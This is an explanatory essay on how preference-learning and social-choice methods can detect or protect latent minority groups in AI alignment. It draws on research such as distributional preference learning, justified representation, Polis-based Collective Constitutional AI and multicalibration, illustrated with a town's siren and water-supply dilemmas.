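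A pick doesn't show how much somebody cares. If each night worker has 12 units of utility at stake and everyone else has only 1, the evening has the higher total utility, but noon still has the higher Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They do not think average utility is always a better guide, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

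Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores. One version estimates an average and a spread. A wide spread suggests that people judge the answer differently because of hidden context, meaning something not recorded in the data. The summary measure for a whole dataset is r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves, with the rest coming from hidden context.

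The researchers tested this on a public collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest reply in half of the pairs, and the less harmful one in the other half. With the average-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half. When the researchers combined the halves without labelling which half each pair came from, r² fell to 0.53, so the method detected that information was missing without identifying what it was.

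The missing information also affected how reliably reward models chose safe replies over harmful ones. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, and paired a harmful reply with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25 percent of the time. A second version of their method preferred it 32 percent of the time when they compared replies by average score, but 13 percent when they used the bottom of each reply's range of scores.

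This is good evidence that comparison data can reveal a conflict nobody has labelled. But the conflict in the experiment was large, with half of the data on each side, and the researchers knew it was there. The method also counts an annotator's random mistakes as hidden context, so a wide spread could come from two groups that disagree or from one careless group.

Later work has mostly confirmed how little anonymous comparisons reveal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the Borda result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a single reward model cannot show whether annotators agreed or were evenly split. She proposes that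 each user's model learn that user's preferences. This could work for the tone of a chatbot's replies, but the town's only siren cannot be set separately for each resident.

### Asking the same person twice

A population of indifferent people can look identical to one split into two opposed halves if each person answers a question only once. Asking each person the same question again distinguishes the two populations.

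| Population of 1,000 | Picks when each person answers once | How often a person contradicts herself when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| All indifferent, picking at random | 500 to 500 | 50% |
| Half firmly for noon, half firmly for evening | 500 to 500 | Never |
| All prefer noon but slip one time in ten | 900 to 100 | 18% |
| 900 firmly for noon, 100 firmly for evening | 900 to 100 | Never |

The last two rows are the ones that matter for the night workers. A developer who collects one pick per person and sees 900 against 100 can conclude that noon is right and a tenth of the picks are errors, and the data would fit that explanation perfectly. But if the explanation were true and fifty residents answered again, the chance that none of them contradicted their first answer would be only about 1 in 20,000.

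*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turned this idea into an exact result. A pick for noon counts as +1 and a pick for evening as −1, and m is the average answer a given person would give if asked many times. The average of m over the population is the overall lean. The variance of m, written τ, measures persistent disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, however erratic their answers are, and 1 if half the population always picks noon and the other half always picks evening.

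One anonymous pick per person reveals only the lean and an upper limit on τ. Asking each person the same question more than once reveals τ itself, which is twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person disagrees with herself. In the town with firm night workers, two random residents disagree 18 percent of the time and nobody disagrees with herself, so τ is 0.36. In the town of careless residents, both rates are 18 percent, so τ is zero.

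A third way to get an even split is for everybody to prefer the answer "neither" but face a form that forces a choice, in which case they may choose at random. Repeating the question cannot separate these people from people who have a view but express it erratically, because both groups contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "neither" button can separate them, and that a developer needs both the button and the repeated questions to measure all three quantities. The button would still not separate Ines, who is indifferent to the water filter, from Omar, who cannot compare the options.

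The theory was checked only on simulated annotators. It assumes that only a person's settled views link her first answer to her second. But real people remember what they said, and an indifferent resident who picks noon again to look consistent would pass for someone with a firm opinion. The second question should therefore probably come some weeks after the first, mixed in with many other questions.

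### Asking two different questions

Repeating a question shows that firm dissenters exist, but finding out whether people who dissent about one thing also dissent about another requires asking the same people about both. Suppose a survey asks residents whether they want a quiet noon and whether they want shops to stay open late. In one town, half the residents want both and half want neither. In another, half want only the quiet noon and half want only the late shops. If each resident answers only one question, the answers to each question split evenly in both towns. If each resident answers both, the two answers always match in the first town and never match in the second.

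In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They represent each possible answer to a question as a list of numbers, as language models do, and each person as a list of weights on those numbers. A person's utility for an answer is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by her weight for it. Given two answers, she picks the one with higher utility. They model the population as a distribution over lists of weights and aim to recover that distribution from people's picks.

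If each person makes one comparison, a developer can recover the average list of weights but cannot measure how people differ around it. Two comparisons per person, on different pairs, are enough to recover the whole distribution, including its fine details, if enough people answer. A single question per person can also recover the distribution if it asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one answer, for almost any fixed threshold of strength.

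The result depends on strong conditions. Utilities must be linear in the numbers that represent the answers. The developer must be able to write a pair of answers that differ in any direction she likes, for example in politeness but not in length. Every person's weights must have the same overall size. This last condition explains why Ge and colleagues can recover an answer's average utility from single comparisons, even though Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. It rules out by assumption a night worker who cares twelve times as much as her neighbours about everything. Like rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, it fixes how much each person counts before anyone has answered.

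According to the survey, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people whose answers vary randomly, as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Other researchers get comparable results by asking people to pick the best of three answers. The agreement is reassuring because these models make different assumptions about how people choose.

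The main practical obstacle is record-keeping. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't record which picks came from the same annotator. Giving each annotator a code number instead of a name would be enough to link them. A developer might then find that the hundred people who want a silent noon also want late shops, and guess that they work at night. The hundred people would still not know about each other. The same links would also help a company that wanted to profile them.

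### Groups hidden by averages

There is some direct evidence that trained models serve small groups worse. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with DPO on artificial dialogues built from an international opinion survey. They tracked how strongly each model favoured the answer a person with a given opinion would choose. This margin rose during training for the most common opinions, but for the rarest it started below zero and kept falling, so more training made the models worse at representing the people who held those opinions.

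In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) studied real annotators in two datasets. PRISM has prompts that include controversial topics, and its more than 1,500 annotators gave details such as their age and education. Community Alignment has questions about cultural values in several languages, and the researchers used the English part. They trained a model with DPO and measured how much more probable it made each annotator's preferred reply than the one she rejected.

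The overall average looked fine in both datasets, but results varied widely with the annotators' education, and the smaller education groups tended to fall below the average. Averaging over comparisons hides this because small groups supply few of them. Giving each group equal weight partly reveals it. Each test used only 425 comparisons, so the figures for the smallest groups must come from very few people, and each figure alone is weak evidence.

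Imai and colleagues propose a training method that needs no group labels and lets the strength of preferences vary between comparisons. They report an improvement of 11.2 points in overall performance on one of their two models, and better averages across groups on PRISM. But the method assumes that people differ only in how sharply they distinguish two replies, not in which one they think is better, so it can represent a night worker who firmly prefers the evening only as someone with a weak preference for noon.

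The researchers could see the gap between education groups because PRISM asked people about their education. There was no reason to ask whether they slept at midday, so a latent group such as midday sleepers could do just as badly without appearing in any breakdown of the results.

One way to look for such groups is to let people write down what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 short statements by PRISM's annotators, from 75 countries, about how an AI system should behave, and sorted them by the values mentioned. Forty-nine percent of the people mentioned truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value.

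Among people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. Two people who pick the same reply as "more truthful" may have opposite reasons, but a comparison records only the pick. Others disagreed openly about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safety rules should be. Many also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two replies can't express.

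Sorting the statements took considerable judgment, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The statements averaged 40 words and people wrote what came to mind, so the 51 percent who did not mention truthfulness probably do not oppose it. Open questions are therefore a good way to discover that a view exists, but they do not reliably measure how many people hold it.

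### Several reward models instead of one

If one set of scores cannot represent people who disagree, developers can train several. The usual approach sorts annotators into groups first, which cannot help a group that nobody has thought of. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small set of weighted reward models without sorting the annotators. The set is calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models preferring the first matches the share of annotators preferring it. For the siren, models with a total weight of 0.9 should favour noon, and the rest should favour the evening.

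They prove that such a set needs only a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε to keep the average squared error below a small number ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable, so they build an approximate one step by step. They train a first reward model on the annotators' shares, measure where its predictions are wrong, train a second to correct those errors, and so on.

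They tried this on four datasets, building eight reward models for each. Three datasets had an average of between 3.5 and 7.6 human annotators per comparison, and the fourth used scores from other AI models. The benchmark was the best result any single reward model could achieve by always siding with the majority. On all four datasets, sets of two to four reward models beat this benchmark on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at about six models. The models in each set also ranked new answers noticeably differently.

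The method helps a small group less than these results suggest. A single model that always predicts the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 where people split 60 to 40, but only 0.1² = 0.01 where they split 90 to 10. Training concentrates on the largest errors, and removing the first error reduces the total sixteen times as much as removing the second. Small panels of annotators make this worse. If a tenth of the annotators work at night, a random panel of four will include no night workers about 66 percent of the time.

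The proofs also allow developers to keep out extreme views by removing reward models that disagree too often with the population. If the night workers disagreed with everybody else about everything, a reward model that represented them perfectly would disagree with a random annotator 90 percent of the time and would be an obvious candidate for removal. If they differed from their neighbours only about noise at midday, their reward model would be less likely to be removed.

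A calibrated set of reward models may not represent anybody's actual views. In the town where half the residents want both a quiet noon and late shops and half want neither, one model could reward only the quiet noon and another only the late shops. Given equal weight, the two would match the even split on each question. Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors acknowledge that they cannot identify the hidden groups from anonymous shares, and they aim only to match the shares. Linking each person's answers would fix the problem in this example. Whether a developer can promise a group a minimum level of service without first finding it is a separate problem.

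### People who answer like everyone else

All of these methods depend on differences between people's answers. The night workers answer differently from other people, so a developer who asks enough people and keeps each person's answers together can find them, even if no night worker knows about the others. The methods cannot find the carriers, because each carrier picks supply A every time, as her neighbours do, and has no reason to press a "neither" button.

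More data would not help. A second town could be exactly like the first except that the variant does not exist and supply A is harmless. Its residents would give the same answers to every question about water, with the same frequencies, so any procedure that uses only those answers must treat the two towns alike. Saravanan and colleagues make the same point about any two populations that produce identical data: a test to tell them apart must be wrong about one of them at least half the time. Ge and colleagues' method would correctly recover the distribution of preferences in the first town, but the carriers' preferences would be in the middle of it with everyone else's.

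By the definition of hidden context, being a carrier isn't hidden context, because it doesn't affect anybody's picks. The college chatbot example shows how belonging to a group can stop being hidden context. Suppose a fifth of the students have low incomes, and those who know they could get a Pell Grant pick answers that mention it. If they all know, the split is 80 to 20, and persistent disagreement, τ, is 0.64. If half of the low-income students wrongly assume that grants are for other people and pick other answers, the split becomes 90 to 10 and τ falls to 0.36. If none of them know they are eligible, all the students pick answers that don't mention the grant, and τ is zero. The data then show perfect agreement, although the low-income students lose by it and have as much at stake as before.

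The carriers might still differ from their neighbours on other questions. Someone who often feels tired may prefer detailed answers about tiredness, and a developer who had linked each person's answers could notice that about a hundred people in town share this interest. This would be a useful clue for a doctor, but it would not show that the water was responsible, and a developer looking for differences of opinion might classify it as a hobby or health interest.

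Comparisons can also record what the carriers want in general. Nearly all the residents would probably prefer an answer that recommends whichever water is least likely to make anyone ill over one that recommends the nicer-tasting water. A language model trained on those comparisons and given a toxicologist's report on the variant could recommend supply B. Without the report, it would probably recommend supply A, and the carriers would rate that answer highly.

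## Methods that protect groups nobody has identified

Even though nobody knows that a latent group exists, a council can protect it by using a method that guarantees something to every group above a certain size, or to every group that the council's records can describe. Counting votes in the right way is enough to protect the night workers. The carriers vote like everyone else, so a method can protect them only if it uses information about people's health.

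### Groups large enough to deserve a place

Suppose the council invites proposals and will adopt ten for the year's plan. Each resident approves as many as she likes. If the council adopts the ten with the most approvals, and the 900 daytime residents all approve the same ten, those fill the plan and the night workers' proposal for a silent noon is left out.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a condition that rules this out. With n voters and k places, if a group of at least n/k voters all approve some common option, at least one of them must approve a winner. In the town, n/k is 1,000/10 = 100, exactly the number of night workers, so at least one of them must approve of something in the plan. The workers don't have to organise or know that the others exist, and the council doesn't have to know about them.

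The council can always meet the condition by picking the proposal with the most approvals, setting aside everyone who approved it, and repeating this with the remaining residents until the plan is full. Suppose this left out a hundred people who all approve a silent noon. The council never set any of them aside, so a silent noon had at least a hundred approvals at each of the ten steps. Each time, the council picked another proposal with at least as many approvals, and so set aside at least a hundred people. After ten steps it would have set aside all thousand residents, which contradicts the assumption that it left out these hundred.

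It is also easy to check a finished plan. For each rejected proposal, a checker only has to count the supporters who approved none of the winning proposals. With a thousand residents, this avoids having to examine more than 10¹³⁹ possible groups of a hundred.

The promise is modest. It covers a hundred night workers but not ninety-nine, and the council keeps it if just one of them likes a new bench in the plan, even if the siren still sounds at noon. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) gives an example with 24 voters and four places, so six voters can claim a place. Electing one candidate with fewer than six supporters satisfies the condition, whoever takes the other three places. A stronger version would require the plan to include something the whole group approves, but this can be impossible. For example, nine people might sit in three rows of three, with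 a separate proposal for each row and each column that only its three members approve. If the plan has three places, any three people who agree can claim one, so six trios have claims to three places.

Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, meets the basic condition in another way. Each voter's utility is 1 for her first approved winner, ½ for her second, ⅓ for her third, and so on, and the rule picks the plan with the highest total. That total is an aggregate utility function with one term per person, so the rule needs no group labels. A tenth proposal for the 900 daytime residents adds 900 × 1/10 = 90, while a silent noon adds 100 × 1 = 100, so the silent noon gets the last place.

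These guarantees help only when there are several places to fill. If the council is choosing a single time for the siren, n/k is the whole town, so the condition does not protect the night workers. The carriers gain nothing however many places there are, because they have no reason to approve a proposal about a variant they have never heard of.

A further problem in online consultations is that few people vote on everything. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) cites a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing with 197 comments, in which the average participant voted on about 5 percent of them. Counting approvals for each comment separately isn't enough to find a fair list. If half the voters approve only comment 1 and the other half approve both 2 and 3, each comment has 50 percent support. A fair list of two must include comment 1, but a platform can identify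 that comment only by asking the same person about two of them. If the platform fixes its questions in advance, the number of voters it needs can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of comments, so doubling the comments could require about 2,000 times as many voters. The paper's method makes the task practical by showing new voters the comments that look most promising given the earlier votes.

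There is some evidence that these rules work on real opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) used statements about the right to protest from panels of up to about 300 Americans. On the divisive questions, rules based on justified representation left fewer people without any opinion they approved of, especially when the list had two or three places. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random. With longer lists, a rule that selected only for variety sometimes did better than the basic justified-representation rules.

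In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models that consult simulated people before answering a contested question. They prove that the simulations can come from a fairly small random sample of the population. For eight billion people and ten responses, their formula gives about 9,000 simulations if the guarantee covers only groups that exceed the usual threshold by four percentage points. A group would then need 14 percent of the population, and the night workers would be too few. In the experiments, the success rate fell as the number of responses rose from three to ten, probably because the method had to represent smaller groups. The tests also measured only how well the chosen simulations represented the other simulations, not the people behind them. Even an accurate simulation of a carrier would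 ask for supply A.

### Groups that software finds in the votes

Polis, an open-source website for public consultations, sorts participants into opinion groups. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software fills in missing votes with the average for each statement, then places everyone on a two-dimensional map whose axes are the two directions in which their votes differ most. It divides the map into two to five clusters, using the number that makes the clusters tightest and best separated.

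In 2015, Taiwanese organisers used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate there. The 1,238 participants in the final analysis formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both groups wanted liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation, and the organisers used such points of agreement in making policy. Polis's two-dimensional map of the votes captured only about 28 percent of their variation, so it could easily have failed to show a smaller disagreement.

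Polis finds points of agreement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose the 900 daytime residents agree that the siren should stay at noon and the 100 night workers do not.

| How the software divides the town | Agreement within each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, with night workers spread evenly | 90% in both | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Five groups, with night workers spread evenly | 90% in all five | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
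| Night workers as a group of their own | 100% and 0% | 0 |

The night workers have a veto if the software identifies them as a group, apart from small adjustments for low vote counts. It probably won't identify them if the town mostly argues about parking.

The AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults cast 38,252 votes, which divided them into two opinion groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The statement about the town's noon siren, which scored 0.81, would have passed. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, on all nine dimensions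 tested, and did equally well at mathematics and language.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection holds for people whose group the software misses, but a group it finds has much more protection than an ordinary minority. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis. This supports methods that don't depend on finding clusters, although people may feel well represented by a summary that omits something important to them.

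Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. But the screen excluded the people most likely to be unaware of their stake in AI. The participants still looked beyond their own concerns, for example by supporting a rule favouring responses that are accessible to people with disabilities.

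### The worst-served tenth

In 2018, the computer scientist Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that does not require identifying any groups. They were concerned about programs that learn from their own users. Such a program may have a low average error and still serve a minority badly. If some of that minority leave, the next round of data contains fewer of them, and the program becomes worse for those who stay. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore trained programs to do well even when the data are reweighted, within a set limit, in the way least favourable to the program.

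In a simple version, developers minimise the average error among the worst-served tenth of people, whoever they are. No group that makes up a tenth of the population can have a higher average error than this, because the worst-served tenth has the highest average of any set that size. Developers need an error for each person and a minimum group size, but no group labels. However, the worst-served tenth may consist largely of people who answered carelessly or whose records are faulty.

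This solves the problem of the council that listed only the east and west sides of town. In that example, supply A gave each carrier −5 and everyone else 10, while B gave everyone 8. Under A, the worst-off tenth averages −5 and the worst-off half averages 7, so the council would choose B whichever of the two it used. It would choose A only if it averaged over more than three-quarters of the town. But if the council relies on residents' reports, the worst-off tenth under A appears to have 10, and the council chooses A again.

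Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied the maximin rule to training on human feedback in 2024. They sorted annotators into clusters, trained a reward model for each cluster, and then trained the language model to raise whichever cluster's reward was lowest. The method can protect a group only if the group appears as a cluster.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues present a method that protects individuals directly. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. They estimate each person's weights from her own choices. They define a model's impact as a list of how far its decisions lean towards each feature, compared with choosing at random. To get a person's welfare, they multiply each item in this list by her weight for that feature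 and add up the results.

A designer can maximise a weighted sum of everybody's welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, or floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify the weighted sum, and prove that floors work like extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below them. Setting the floor at the highest level that everybody can reach gives the maximin rule. When they used data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, ordinary training left some of those people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented large losses but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more.

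This calculation would normally omit effects that people do not perceive. If the model always chooses supply A over supply B, a person's welfare is half the difference between her utilities for them, because a random choice would have given her A half the time. A carrier's own choices suggest a difference of 2, so her calculated welfare is +1. The real difference is −48, so her real welfare is −24. A floor of zero is intended to ensure that nobody does worse than under random choice, but it would allow supply A because her calculated welfare is above zero.

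Adding illness as a feature would not be enough, because the features describe an option in the same way for everyone, and A makes only some people ill. The designer would need separate features for each person and a forecast of who would become ill. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that the guarantees are only approximate if the features leave out something people care about, but for the carriers the approximation would have the wrong sign.

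### Forecasts that are right for every subgroup

In the second town, supply A is harmless, but people answer every question about water just as people in the first town do. The two towns' clinic records would differ once residents had drunk the water for a few years, so methods that use measured outcomes can detect harm to the carriers when methods that use opinions cannot.

An accurate average is not enough, though. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but exactly right about the whole population.

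Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a condition called multicalibration in 2018 to prevent such errors. The developers choose a class of subgroups, such as all those defined by up to four items in a person's records. With twenty yes-or-no items, there are 87,440 of these. Each forecast must be about right within every subgroup. If the model gives some members of a subgroup a 60 percent chance of illness, about 60 percent of those people must become ill. The condition exempts sets of people too small to measure.

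Developers can start with any forecast and correct it step by step, without guessing beforehand which subgroup matters. They look for a subgroup where the forecast and the recorded outcomes disagree by more than a permitted amount, change the forecast for those people, and look again. If the subgroup is a share m of the population and the gap is d, each correction reduces the average squared error by md². That error starts no higher than 1 and can't go below zero, so the corrections must end.

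Suppose a neighbouring town with the same share of carriers has used supply A for ten years, and its clinic recorded who developed the illness. A forecast for the council's own residents depends on what else the clinic recorded.

| What the records include | Forecast of illness under supply A | Expected total for A |
|---|---|---|
| The variant | 100% for the 100 carriers, 0% for the rest | 5,000 |
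| A correlate: grandparents from one valley, true of 140 residents, 84 of them carriers | 60% for the 140, about 2% for the rest | 5,000 |
| Nothing related to the variant | 10% for everyone | 5,000 |

In the second row, correcting an initial 10 percent forecast for the 140 people reduces the error by 0.14 × 0.5² = 0.035. In the third row, the 10 percent forecast passes every test, although it is wrong for every individual.

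The council can compute the sum of utilities correctly in all three cases, and it chooses B each time. To protect the carriers as a group, it needs to know about the variant or something correlated with it. This matters most when the sum favours the option that harms them. With only thirty carriers, the total favours A, but a council that knew about the valley could pipe A to the town and deliver other water to the families at risk. It could also apply a rule that prioritises the worst-off to people's forecasts, though this rule would be useless if everybody had the same forecast.

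Multicalibration ensures that a forecast matches the records, but it does not show that the water causes the illness. The neighbouring town might have an old factory that makes people ill, so the council should compare the town's residents with similar people who drink different water. If nobody has drunk from supply A, there are no outcomes to learn from. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that very small subgroups are a problem, because a few chance illnesses can make a group of twenty people look high-risk.

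### Voting on goals and forecasting the means

An accurate forecast of illness doesn't settle how much illness matters compared with taste. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) ask the public about goals and ask experts how to achieve them. In their example, Alice judges a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she isn't a doctor and may pick a dangerous reply. Her pick depends on both a goal and a prediction, and if the reply is dangerous, only the prediction is wrong. Mira makes the same kind of mistake when she picks supply A.

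Konya and colleagues tried this on questions about mental health, with about 600 Americans and seven experts. The public supplied the ideas for the goals and voted on versions the experts had refined. Between 96 and 98 percent of the public supported the final sets of goals. The experts then helped write rules for the chatbot and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each goal. A language model scored 65 replies by these rules, and its scores correlated with the experts' judgments at 0.84.

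In the town, nearly everyone would vote for water that tastes pleasant and makes nobody ill. The carriers would vote for both goals without knowing that the second especially affected them. If the experts knew about the variant, they could recommend B based on the carriers' own votes.

The scoring formula could still produce the wrong answer. A rule's score for a goal is the share of experts who think it would help minus the share who think it would hurt, and its overall score is the average over all the goals. Suppose seven experts agree that A serves the goal of pleasant taste. One of them, a toxicologist, knows that it makes carriers ill, and the other six expect no effect on health. A scores +1 for taste and −1/7 for health, an average of 0.43, which is higher than the 0.35 average for the rules in the study. Even if all seven knew about the variant, A would score +1 and −1, an average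 of zero, because the formula gives a slightly nicer taste as much weight as a slow illness. The council would need to weigh the evidence and the goals as well as count the experts.

High support for the goals comes partly from leaving conflicts between them undecided. The fully informed residents could all support both goals and still vote 900 to 100 for A. Konya and colleagues checked that their goals had broad support across age, religion, party and several other characteristics, but they chose these characteristics in advance, so the check would have missed people who sleep at midday.

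### Who chooses the records, the measure and the forecaster

Somebody has to choose the class of subgroups, the outcome and the forecaster. A critic could say that this only moves the listing of groups to where fewer people will notice it. If an official removes ancestry from the clinic's records, she also removes every subgroup that depends on it, and the forecast will still pass its tests for the rest. She might do this to protect people's privacy. But she has less power than an official who writes a list. To hide the carriers on purpose, she would have to remove everything that correlates with the variant, and she can't do that until she knows what the variant is.

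The choice of outcome is a more serious difficulty. If carriers rarely see a doctor, a forecast of diagnoses can be accurate and still miss most of their illness, as health surveys in India miss illness among the poor. Deaths are harder to overlook but come too late. A council could track several outcomes and investigate when they disagree, which would be better than relying on any one, but no measure of health would capture what the sacred spring means to Tess.

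A forecaster may have an interest in the result, for example if she works for the company that sells supply A. But her forecast, unlike a judgment about how much taste is worth, can be checked against what happens, provided somebody keeps measuring after the council has decided. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their floors give power to whoever sets them, and they don't say who that should be. They add that ordinary training on human feedback already involves such choices, since developers decide who labels the data. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ordinary training is neutral, but it doesn't show that whoever sets the floors will set them well.

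### Trustees for people who cannot speak for themselves

The council could also appoint a trustee for people who do not know they have a stake. English courts can already appoint someone to represent people who are unborn or hard to identify, for example in a dispute over a family trust. A trustee for "anyone whom the new water supply would harm" could start work before anybody knew whether such people existed.

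Large drug trials use a similar method, in which an independent board looks at the results while patients and their doctors still don't know who is taking the drug. In 2002, researchers stopped part of the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone treatment with more than 16,000 women, because its board concluded that the risks exceeded the benefits. The treatment caused about eight extra cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women. No patient could have noticed this increase from her own experience, and a survey of the patients would not have revealed it.

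The board's advantage was its access to outcomes, so a trustee who only held meetings with residents would do little for the carriers. With the right powers, however, she could order new tests, which a forecasting program cannot do with a fixed set of records. She could insist that the council try supply A on volunteers of varied ancestry, and ask for blood samples if a few of them became ill. She could also follow up a complaint that didn't fit any category in the clinic's files.

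The people she represented could not instruct her or dismiss her, and she might mistake her own opinions for their interests. The charge of paternalism is weaker if her mandate covers only goals that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding serious illness, and leaves questions of taste and religion to the residents. She would also need a threshold for raising an objection. Somebody is probably sensitive to something in every water supply, including B, so vetoing every risk to anyone would leave the town without water.
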